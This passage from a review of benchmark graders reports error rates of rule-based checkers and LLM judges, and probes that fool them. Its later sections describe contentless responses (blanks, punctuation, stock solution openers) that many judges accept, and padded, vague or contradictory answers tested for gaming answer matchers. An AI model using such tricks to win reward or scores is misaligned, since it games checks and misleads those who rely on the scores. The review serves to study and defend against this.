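Huang and colleagues report these results as recall, which is 1 minus the strict rate. Recall was 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 in general science, where answers vary more in form. Because the labels follow the reference, none of these errors come from faulty references. Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of correct answers from the two stronger model types than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and so harder to match.

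Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was about 0.99 or higher in mathematics and at least 0.98 in science. On the hardest of the four sets, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. These figures imply a lenient rate of about 1% if half of the answers were correct, and about 10% if 90% were correct.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a small language model to recheck rejected answers, reports a larger audit with a result that looks far worse. The researchers generated four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models reviewed these, and a response counted as correct only if both marked it correct. By that test, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers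 read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, and the strict rate is much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted roughly 774,000. If all of those were right, there were about 861,000 correct responses, and the checker rejected 87,000 of them, or 10%. This rough estimate falls within the range that Huang and colleagues found.

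The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the reference or the response. For example, one reference reads "Any odd number of participants", and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause, and notation was the third, as when the reference gives an interval and the response gives an inequality. A few of Xu and colleagues' examples are debatable, such as a response of 1.3% for a reference of 1.27%.

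### Four configurations, one set of rewrites

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made a strict error, so Xin needed no labels.

The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, but Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the percentages cover different sets. Xin also reports results for the remaining kinds, so readers can calculate each configuration's acceptance rate over all 31,266 rewrites.

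| Configuration | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade: string, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, which it was never claimed to handle. Every verdict the cascade gave was correct, and it fell short only on inputs where it crashed or timed out. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites, so a paper that names Math-Verify without its settings does not fully identify its grader.

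Trivial changes to whitespace or punctuation account for 93% of the default setting's failures. For example, it accepted the LaTeX for 1/2 but rejected the same LaTeX followed by a full stop or a line break. The 93% partly reflects the test's design, since half of the rewrites were of this kind. The setting rejected 37% of them and nearly the same share of the rewritten sets. Hugging Face had announced in 2025 that Math-Verify completely fixed the old leaderboard's problems, which included comparing sets.

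Xin's percentages don't estimate strict rates on real answers, because models don't produce these variants in the proportions Xin used. Math-Verify's strict rate of 5–12% in Huang and colleagues' data is a better guide to practice. Xin's test is more useful for finding which rule to repair.

### Rules that accept wrong answers

Programmers usually respond to strict errors by loosening a rule, which can let wrong answers in. In question answering, the usual step is to accept any response that contains the reference. In Feng and colleagues' pilot, switching from exact match to this rule cut the number of rejected correct answers from 48 to 19 but raised the number of accepted wrong answers from 0 to 2, out of 26. The rule would accept "it was 1996, not 1995" when the reference is "1995". It also still rejects some correct answers that are written differently from the reference. Wang, Cheng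 and colleagues describe a response that gave a release date as "September 8, 2010" and failed because the reference was "8 September 2010".

In mathematics, the loose rule is often a numeric tolerance. The cascade in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it can accept a rounded decimal for a fraction. It applies the same tolerance to whole numbers, where an answer that is off by one differs from a reference N by 1/N and falls within the tolerance once N reaches 10,000. Of the 1,287 off-by-one answers Xin tested, the cascade accepted every one with a reference of at least 10,000 and rejected the rest. The other three configurations accepted none. The cascade's overall acceptance rate of 16% only reflects how many of the references were that large. On a set of counting problems with answers in the millions, a model could miscount slightly every time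 and still get full marks.

Other loose rules also accept wrong answers. A checker that deletes units will accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". One open-source grading script accepts numbers 100 times too large or too small so that 50 can match 50%, which means it also accepts 500 when the reference is 5. The partial parse in the old leaderboard code could have caused the same kind of error. If the checker had read the reference as 0 too, any equation ending in "= 0" could have matched it.

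### Few lenient errors and a wrong score

These exceptions are narrow, and a typical rule-based checker is usually right when it accepts an answer. But a benchmark score also depends on the rejections. With no lenient errors to offset the strict ones, the score equals the model's true accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the strict rate, so it is always too low. If a model answered 60% of general-science questions correctly, the strict rates that Huang and colleagues measured there would produce scores of about 21% with Verl, 28% with Math-Verify and 35% with Qwen-Math, even though nearly every answer the checkers accepted was right.

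A rule-based checker can change how models rank if it rejects a larger share of correct answers from some models than from others. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models on its old leaderboard with Math-Verify, scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but those of the Qwen models more than doubled and those of the DeepSeek models nearly tripled. The DeepSeek models had usually put their answers in a box, where the old checker could not find them. Hugging Face was promoting its own tool and gave no human labels for the newly accepted answers, so some of the gain could be lenient error, though that part is probably small given the precision that Huang and colleagues measured for Math-Verify.

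## How often LLM judges disagree with people, and in which direction

Rule-based checkers reject correct answers because nobody can program every equivalence in advance. Trained classifiers were an early attempt to learn equivalence from examples instead. BEM appeared in 2022 and PEDANTS, a classifier built on the rules of quiz-bowl competitions, in 2024. EVOUNA's human labels, released between the two, let researchers test graders on the full sentences that chatbots write.

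Both classifiers erred more often on the lenient side when Feng and colleagues ran them on those answers. Long reference lists may be partly why. The classifiers compare an answer with one reference at a time, and the researchers kept the highest score, so every extra spelling of the reference gave a wrong answer another chance to score well. A stricter cutoff would replace some lenient errors with strict ones, but it wouldn't make the classifiers as good as LLM judges at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With either classifier, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the three LLM judges in the same test.

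### Early judges and vague answers

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test of LLM judges given a reference answer. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and eleven LLMs marked the answers. The researchers chose trivia because people seldom disagree about which answers are correct. Three annotators marked 1,200 answers and agreed with their majority vote 98.5% of the time, a Scott's pi of 0.96. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reached a pi of 0.87 or 0.88.

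To find out which mistakes the judges missed, the researchers sorted 900 outputs from a small Llama model by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the under-specified ones. Llama-3 70B rejected 97% and 23%, respectively. The two judges therefore made lenient errors on about 66% and 77% of the under-specified answers.

Some of those errors are debatable. One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the study's example of an under-specified answer, "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", omits the numerals for the last three. Many quizmasters would accept it, so part of what the study records as leniency is a disagreement about how precise the answer must be.

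Thakur and colleagues also estimated how each judge leans overall, using a simple model. A judge gives the right verdict with probability Pc. The rest of the time it ignores the evidence and accepts the answer with probability P+. A wrong answer gets through only in the second case, and a correct answer fails only in the second case, so the two error rates follow directly:

- lenient rate = (1 − Pc) × P+
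- strict rate = (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

They add up to 1 − Pc, which means that Pc is the same quantity as Youden's J. The published estimates give these rates:

| Judge | Pc (Youden's J) | P+ | Lenient rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
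| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |

All but one of these judges lean lenient, and the exception, JudgeLM, is fine-tuned for judging. Yet the same study reports that the judges closest to people made more strict errors than lenient ones. Both can be true if most of the answers were correct, because a low rate of strict errors on many correct answers can produce more errors than a high rate of lenient errors on a few wrong ones. In this model, strict errors outnumber lenient ones whenever the share of correct answers exceeds P+. For GPT-4 Turbo, that share would have to exceed 69%, which is plausible. For Llama-3 70B, it would have to exceed 90%, which is hard to believe when the nine models that gave the answers include the smallest Llama 2. The estimates of P+ are probably too rough to rely on for individual judges, but the drop in J from the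 best judges to the worst is too large to dismiss.

### Judging without a reference

The judges in Thakur's study were given the reference answer. Without it, a judge is less accurate and its errors shift toward leniency. The MATH comparison described earlier showed a large drop in agreement, but it measured agreement with a rule-based checker. Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison with human labels on two exam benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are often in words.

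Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the researchers removed the options, had four models answer freely, and used the correct option as the reference. Two of the researchers rated each response against the reference on a scale from 1 to 5, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether the question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one right answer. The researchers kept the questions that met both conditions, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, for the comparison.

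When given the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 and a recent Llama model agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came close. Judges without the reference did much worse, and more than 80% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without it were lenient. Judges with the reference produced accuracy scores similar to those from people, which suggests that their lenient and strict errors roughly cancelled out, but the study does not report the two rates separately for these judges.

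Chandak and colleagues measured how hard it is to judge answers without a reference by showing models each multiple-choice option separately and asking whether it was correct. A model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Pass rates were close to the same models' accuracy at answering the question from scratch, and smaller models were worse at checking than at answering. A judge that cannot solve a problem can rely on little except whether the response looks sound, and wrong answers from a good model usually look sound. The researchers suspect that judges often mark answers correct after a superficial reading.

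This is why a high agreement figure for "LLM judges" means little unless we know whether they had the reference answer. Even with the reference, Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, was a poor matcher, and Chandak and colleagues argue that LLM matching became trustworthy only with the models of the following two years.

### Agreement close to the human ceiling

Several later studies found almost no disagreement. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade short answers in mathematics, trivia and reading comprehension. To validate the judge, two annotators marked 400 of the answers, half correct and half incorrect, against the references without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with one annotator on 98.8% and with the other on 96.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other on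 97.5%.

Those percentages correspond to 5, 15 and 10 disagreements. Because the verdicts are yes-or-no, only one breakdown fits these counts. Both annotators disagreed with the judge on 5 answers, and they disagreed with each other on 10 more, where the judge always gave the same verdict as the first annotator. So both annotators considered about 1% of the verdicts wrong, and they disagreed with each other on about 2%. Chauhan and colleagues do not report how many of those 5 errors were lenient and how many were strict.

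Integer answers are even easier to grade. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with fixed rules on questions with whole-number answers from *KCSAT-ML*, a benchmark built from Korean university entrance exams. The rules extracted an answer from 70,431 responses. Of these, the judge accepted 351 (0.50%) that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 (0.19%) that the rules accepted. These percentages are shares of all the responses compared, so they are not lenient and strict rates, and no person checked whether the judge or the rules were right.

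Most of the disagreements seem to come from errors in the rules. The rules and the judge disagreed on 20 of the 44,982 responses that put the answer in a box or contained only the answer. Nearly all the other disagreements came from responses where applying the rules meant guessing which number was the answer, and Park and colleagues found that the number chosen was typically an intermediate result. However, the comparison leaves out about 24,600 responses from which the rules extracted no answer, and a judge can make mistakes on those.

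### Credit for unfinished work

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked at responses without a clear final answer. They graded 997 responses to mathematics problems twice, once with a symbolic checker and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was given the reference answer. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected only 1 that the checker accepted.

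The counts alone don't establish which grader was wrong, so an author reviewed 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing the verdicts. Six responses ended too early to assess. The judge was right about 24 of the remaining 34. In 18 of those 24, the checker had failed to match a correct answer, and in the other 6, the reference was defective. The judge made lenient errors on the remaining 10.

Eight of those 10 were responses that stopped mid-reasoning and never gave a final answer. GPT-5.5 accepted them anyway, apparently because the reasoning was going well. When the checker had found an answer but couldn't parse it, the judge was wrong in only 1 of 22 cases.

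Scaling the sample up to all 127 disagreements gives about 40 lenient errors. If every response that both graders rejected was wrong, the lenient rate is about 5% and the strict rate is under 1%. The true lenient rate may be somewhat higher, because the judge also accepted the six responses that ended too early to assess. Counting those as lenient errors would raise the estimate to about 51, or 7% of wrong answers. However, many responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the sample probably contained more unfinished work than a benchmark with a generous limit would.

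The same study shows why comparing a judge with a rule-based checker cannot establish whether the judge errs toward leniency or strictness. In an earlier audit of 400 responses, an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 59 that the checker rejected and rejected none that the checker accepted. The GPT-5.5 review traced about two-thirds of such disagreements to the checker or the references, so Wang, Ma and colleagues treat the 59 as an upper limit on the small judge's lenient errors.

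### Three judges of the same algebra

*Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) had the largest set of human labels. Six language models stood in for students, each writing 150 worked solutions to each of 20 college algebra questions. People graded all 18,000 solutions by hand. Three OpenAI models then compared each solution with the answer key, with instructions to count equivalent answers as correct.

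The lenient and strict error rates can be calculated from the published agreement rates and scores. A judge's disagreements with people are its lenient errors plus its strict errors, and its score minus the human score is its lenient errors minus its strict errors. People marked 44.0% of the solutions correct and GPT-4o marked 47.9% correct, a gap of 3.9 points, and the two disagreed on 9.4% of solutions. GPT-4o therefore made lenient errors on 6.6% of all solutions and strict errors on 2.7%. Its lenient rate was 12% of the solutions people marked wrong, and its strict rate was 6% of those they marked correct.

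By the same method, GPT-4.1-mini had a lenient rate of 6% and a strict rate of 5%, while GPT-4.1-nano had a lenient rate of 7% and a strict rate of 9%. Given the same answers and prompt, the smallest model leaned slightly strict and the largest leaned lenient.

Error rates vary much more on individual questions. On question 16, GPT-4.1-nano rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct solutions, while GPT-4o rejected 8% of them and accepted 15% of the wrong ones. On question 6, GPT-4o accepted 36% of the wrong solutions and GPT-4.1-nano only 6%. Taking a majority of ten verdicts raised agreement by no more than 1.3 points for any judge, so most of these errors are consistent for a given judge and question rather than chance variation between runs. Bhandari and Pardos were surprised that judges given the answer key did not come closer to 100% agreement, but they did not examine the individual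 errors.

### Why the references and the answers matter

The table below compares these rates with those from studies described earlier. All the judges had a reference answer. The rates for Thakur, Valjakka, Bhandari and Wang are calculated from published figures.

| Study | Judge | Answers | Lenient rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia | 9% | 4% |
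| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, yes or no | Trivia and web searches | 3% | 20% |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fire-safety law | 3% | 15% |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Answers by Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 50% |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | The same answers | 56% | 9% |
| Bhandari and Pardos | GPT-4o | Algebra solutions | 12% | 6% |
| Bhandari and Pardos | GPT-4.1-nano | The same solutions | 7% | 9% |
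| Wang, Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | about 5% | under 1% |

No single tendency of language models could explain both the second row and the last. The most important difference between them is the references. In the trivia study, the labels were based on the facts, but the judge saw only EVOUNA's incomplete references. The judge's strict rate of 20% is close to the 22% that copying EVOUNA's labels exactly would have produced, so it reflects EVOUNA's flaws more than DeepSeek's.

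To test whether incomplete references cause strict errors, Feng and colleagues used 26 answers from their development data that EVOUNA marks incorrect and their annotators marked correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The higher scores are consistent with incomplete references causing the strict errors.

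Labels based on the reference answers hide this problem. Chauhan's annotators, like the judge, compared answers with the references, so both would mark an answer wrong if it was missing from the reference list, even if it was correct. A judge with a 1% error rate against such labels could easily have a 20% error rate against the facts.

The type of answer also matters because some answers take more judgment to compare than others. GPT-5.5 and the symbolic checker disagreed on 18% of responses to NuminaMath problems, whose answers include formulas, sets and conditions in words, but on 0.7% of responses to AIME problems, whose answers are always integers. In trivia, a vague answer is harder to reject than a wrong name. The LLM judges in the EVOUNA comparison also did better on one trivia set than another, with a balanced error of about 7% on TriviaQA questions and about 15% on questions that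 people had typed into a search engine.

A judge can be too lenient or too strict with a vague answer. Thakur's judges accepted vague answers that people rejected, while Feng's yes-or-no judge rejected "Melbourne", which people accepted, in the Dame Edna example. Both disagreements are about how precise an answer must be, and their direction depends on how demanding each study's annotators were.

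### Why the judge, the prompt and the sample matter

Weak LLM judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Among the judges Thakur tested, the weaker ones accepted about as many correct answers as the stronger ones but rejected far fewer wrong ones. Some of the weaker judges accepted answers such as "Yes" or "Sure". A plausible reason is that rejecting a wrong answer requires detecting the detail that differs from the reference, whereas a correct answer is easy to accept when it resembles the reference.

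As judges improve, they therefore tend to make fewer lenient errors first. The strict errors that remain come largely from incomplete references, which better matching cannot fix. This would explain why early studies reported leniency while the EVOUNA comparison, which used a 2026 model, found strictness. However, GPT-5.5 was still lenient toward unfinished work, and GPT-4o graded algebra less accurately than two smaller and newer models, so neither size nor general ability reliably predicts how a model will judge.

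The wording of the prompt can shift a judge's errors between lenient and strict. Feng and colleagues gave the same model three prompts. The yes-or-no prompt told it to give 0 to any answer that was not completely accurate and sufficient, including partly correct ones. The five-point prompt allowed partial credit. With partial credit, lenient error was about 4 points higher and strict error about 4 points lower, so the balanced error was almost the same. Some of that shift comes from the scoring itself, because an answer that gets half credit counts as half an error whether people marked it right or wrong. The fire-safety judge's strictness may also come partly from its prompt, as noted earlier.

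The two judges in Valjakka's study differed in both prompt and model, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Thakur's results suggest that detailed instructions matter less for good judges. GPT-4 Turbo and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models agreed with people about equally well under four prompts of increasing detail, while most weaker judges got worse as the prompts grew longer.

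A prompt may also let a judge decline to give a verdict, which can make it look more accurate than it is. Feng's three judges had this option. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely used it, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, given the same prompts, declined 8% to 13% of the answers. Terra's balanced error was 5% to 8% on the labelled answers it scored, against 11% to 12% for DeepSeek. But on the 285 labelled answers that every Terra grader scored, Terra's error was about 5% and DeepSeek's just under 6%, so most of Terra's apparent advantage came from skipping hard cases. The skipped cases were probably not a random mix. In an earlier test of four graders run with DeepSeek, 79% to 89% of the answers that got a "cannot judge" verdict were correct, so a benchmark that counted such verdicts as failures would add mostly strict errors.

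The choice of sample has an equally large effect. Feng's labelled sample deliberately over-represented answers on which the graders disagreed. The lowest balanced error among the eight traditional graders was 11% with weights to correct for this and 23% without them. Chandak's study did the opposite by filtering out more than half of the questions. Its near-human agreement is a fair result for well-posed questions, but it provides little evidence about the questions where judges and people are most likely to differ.

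Favouritism is a commonly suspected cause of leniency because the judge and the model under test are often the same or closely related. When the judge has a reference answer, the evidence is mostly against favouritism. Chauhan's Gemini judge agreed with people equally well on answers by Gemini and by GPT-4o, Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in their matchers, and GPT-4o was strict when it graded its own answers about fire-safety law.

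### The limits of human labels

All these rates are calculated as if the human verdict were always correct, but the verdicts often come from a few people who are not experts. Two of the researchers labelled Chandak's data, and they acknowledge that some questions require subject knowledge. One author reviewed the GPT-5.5 disagreements. Thakur's team used three annotators to establish that people agree, then used one per answer for the rest of the study. Feng's annotators were unpaid colleagues and acquaintances, who disagreed on 44 of 400 answers.

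Disputed labels noticeably change the measured error of a good judge. For Feng's yes-or-no judge, the balanced error was 11.2% after a third person settled the 44 disputes. It would have been 12.6% if every dispute had been settled in the first annotator's favor, 12.8% if every one had been settled in the second's, and 10.1% if the disputed answers had been left out. The ranking of the graders stays the same, but the second digit of any of these figures means little.

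Random human labeling errors can also make an accurate grader look lenient when most answers are correct, or strict when most are wrong. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, that people mislabel 2% of the answers at random, and that the grader is perfect. People will mark 18 of the correct answers wrong and 2 of the wrong answers correct. The grader will accept the 18 correct answers among the 116 that people marked wrong, for a measured lenient rate of about 16%. It will reject the 2 wrong answers among the 884 that people marked correct, for a measured strict rate of about 0.2%. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the two rates would swap.

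Question 9 in the algebra study may be an example of a related problem. People marked 90% of its solutions correct, while all three judges marked about 99% correct. Each judge accepted more than nine in ten of the solutions that people had marked wrong, far above its usual rate. Random slips by the human graders don't explain this, because they would have had to mark too many correct solutions wrong, about a tenth of them. The wrong solutions may have contained an error that all three models failed to detect. Or the human graders may have enforced a requirement in the question, such as a particular form for the answer, that the judges could not check because their prompt contained the solution and the answer key but not the question.

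## Testing a grader with answers whose verdict is already known

People sometimes disagree about whether an answer is correct, and labelling answers takes time. A tester can avoid both problems with a probe, an answer built so that the tester knows the right verdict in advance. For example, a grader that rejects an exact copy of the reference answer has made a strict error, and a grader that accepts a blank response has made a lenient error.

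Probes can also reveal failures that a labelled sample would probably miss. Suppose one response in a thousand is blank and a grader accepts every blank response. A random sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no blanks. If it contains one, the grader's agreement with people falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A tester who suspects the problem can instead submit blank responses to 500 different questions and count how many the grader accepts.

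### Types of probe

| Probe | Right verdict | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| The reference, word for word | Accept | Strict |
| An equivalent rewrite of the reference | Accept | Strict |
| A near miss, such as a number that is off by one | Reject | Lenient |
| A response with no content | Reject | Lenient |
| Several conflicting answers | Usually reject | Lenient |

The last row includes "usually" because benchmarks have different rules for responses that offer several answers. The other verdicts are hard to dispute if the reference is sound.

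A tester needs both correct and incorrect answers, since a grader that rejects everything would pass every test for leniency. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Missing verdicts also need a separate count. Xin, who audited rule-based checkers with rewrites and near misses, points out that a checker that crashes on every near miss would otherwise get credit for rejecting them all.

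### Repeating or replacing the reference

Thakur and colleagues gave LLM judges the reference answers to trivia questions as the responses to grade. Many of the judges sometimes rejected them, even though a program that compares two strings would get every item right. The researchers also submitted wrong answers unrelated to the question. Most judges rejected a response that merely repeated the question, but several were less reliable with one-word replies of agreement. Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of these dummy answers, although it agreed with people fairly well on real ones.

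Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge can detect a wrong name by comparing it with the reference, but that when the response is unrelated to the question, the judge may mistakenly grade the reference instead and mark it correct.

*Judging Against the Reference* makes the test harder by replacing the correct reference with a wrong one and pairing it with two sentence-length answers. One matches the wrong reference, so the judge must accept it. The other gives the original answer, so the judge must reject it. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by the facts would score 0%.

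The figures below are for SciQ, a set of science questions, with each replacement drawn at random from other answers of the same type.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

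The drop was particularly severe for answers that matched the replacement reference, which judges often rejected. In another experiment, the drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given, which links these errors to the judges' own knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. Faulty references in real datasets are usually more believable. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77.1% when the wrong reference was plausible. The judges' rejections count as errors only when measured against the reference, because the rejected answers were in fact false.

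### Responses with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the largest of these tests of leniency. They gave twelve judges, two of which they had trained themselves, ten contentless responses to each of 18,252 questions from five datasets. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were headings or stock phrases that might open a solution, three of them translations of the same heading. They gave every judge the reference answer and also instructed the general-purpose judges to reject any unclear or incomplete solution, so accepting any of the ten responses was an error.

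The table gives the average lenient rate over the ten responses. The last column gives each judge's kappa with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers, if Zhao and colleagues measured it.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 0.88 |
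| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | – |

Multi-subject contains factual and commonsense questions, NaturalReasoning contains open-ended questions from many fields, and the other three are mathematics sets of increasing difficulty.

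A grader's agreement with people on ordinary answers barely predicts these failures. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well, yet Qwen accepted 67% of the contentless responses across the five datasets and GPT-4o accepted 15%. General-Verifier, a small judge trained for the task, had the lowest agreement (kappa) in the table but one of the lower lenient rates. The 500 ordinary answers probably included few or no contentless responses, because the model that wrote them had been asked to explain its thinking and then state a final answer.

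A grader can also do well on one dataset and badly on another. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 both accepted fewer than 1% of the contentless responses on Multi-subject, but Claude accepted about a quarter of them on MATH and o1 accepted more than a sixth on GSM8K. Results depend just as much on which responses are tested. On AIME questions, General-Verifier accepted one stock phrase 87% of the time but accepted six of the other nine responses 0.1% of the time or less, so a test using only those six would have missed the problem.

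Larger models did not reliably accept fewer contentless responses. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its agreement with people was low (kappa 0.10). The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts, with mixed effects. Qwen2.5-72B's lenient rate on Multi-subject fell from 51% to 5%, but Qwen2.5-7B's lenient rate on GSM8K rose from 13% to 88%.

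### Hiding the question

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves, compare their own solution with the reference, and accept the response if the two match, regardless of what the response contains. They occasionally saw Claude 4 solve the question itself. They therefore repeated the test with only the response and the reference in the prompt, so that the judge had no question to solve.

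| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, question shown | Question hidden | Qwen2.5-7B, question shown | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation well, but the NaturalReasoning results do not, because Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the contentless responses without seeing the question. The references in that dataset are often long, so the judge may have graded the reference instead of the solution, though nobody has tested this. Thakur and colleagues suspected something similar of their judges.

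Hiding the question may also cause strict errors, which this experiment could not detect because every response in it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, since judging whether two answers mean the same thing often requires knowing the question. The question can matter in mathematics too, as the earlier example of 45° and π/4 shows.

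### Retraining on truncated solutions

The same researchers also tried to remove the weakness through training. They started with 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually described what the solution would do. They labelled all 20,000 of these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set.

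The smaller retrained judge accepted 0.1% of the contentless responses across the five datasets, and the larger one accepted 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% without this training. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model but was trained on the original 160,000 examples alone, accepted only 1.1%, so most of that improvement did not come from the fragments. The fragments did help with the worst cases. The highest lenient rate for any single response on any dataset was 11.5% for Multi-sub RM and 2.9% for the smaller retrained judge.

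There is little sign that training on so many rejected fragments made the judge too strict. The smaller judge had a kappa with people of 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, and was slightly more accurate on a hard public test of graders (84.4% against 82.5%). Separate strict rates would be better evidence than either figure. Gupta and Joshi note that Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judges only offline and did not use them to train a model.

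### Padded, hedged and contradictory answers

Models can also give long or evasive answers that contain some real content. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether such answers score better than plain ones. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered about 3,500 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in four ways:

- normally
- at greater length, with no added content
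- vaguely, with several possible answers, when the model was unsure
- with the correct answer near the start and a contradictory one later

Four small LLM judges compared the responses with the references. Khatore and colleagues report that all three manipulations lowered the average score, except when Gemma-2-2B judged GPQA Diamond. Their detailed results for the vague answers also show a few small score increases with other judges.

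The contradictory answers are the clearest test of leniency. They scored lower than the models' normal answers, even though each was supposed to contain the correct answer. A judge that only checked whether the reference appeared in the response would have given them nearly full marks.

The other two results are harder to interpret because those responses had no right verdict fixed in advance. In one published example, the normal answer says that certain wavelengths are one-ninth as long as hydrogen's, while the vague version says they are shorter, often by a factor that depends on the square of the atomic number. The atomic number is 3, whose square is 9, so a judge could accept the vague version for implying the right factor or reject it for not giving a definite one. Padding should not change the verdict, so a lower score for padded answers suggests either that the judges made extra strict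 errors or that the models introduced mistakes as they wrote more.

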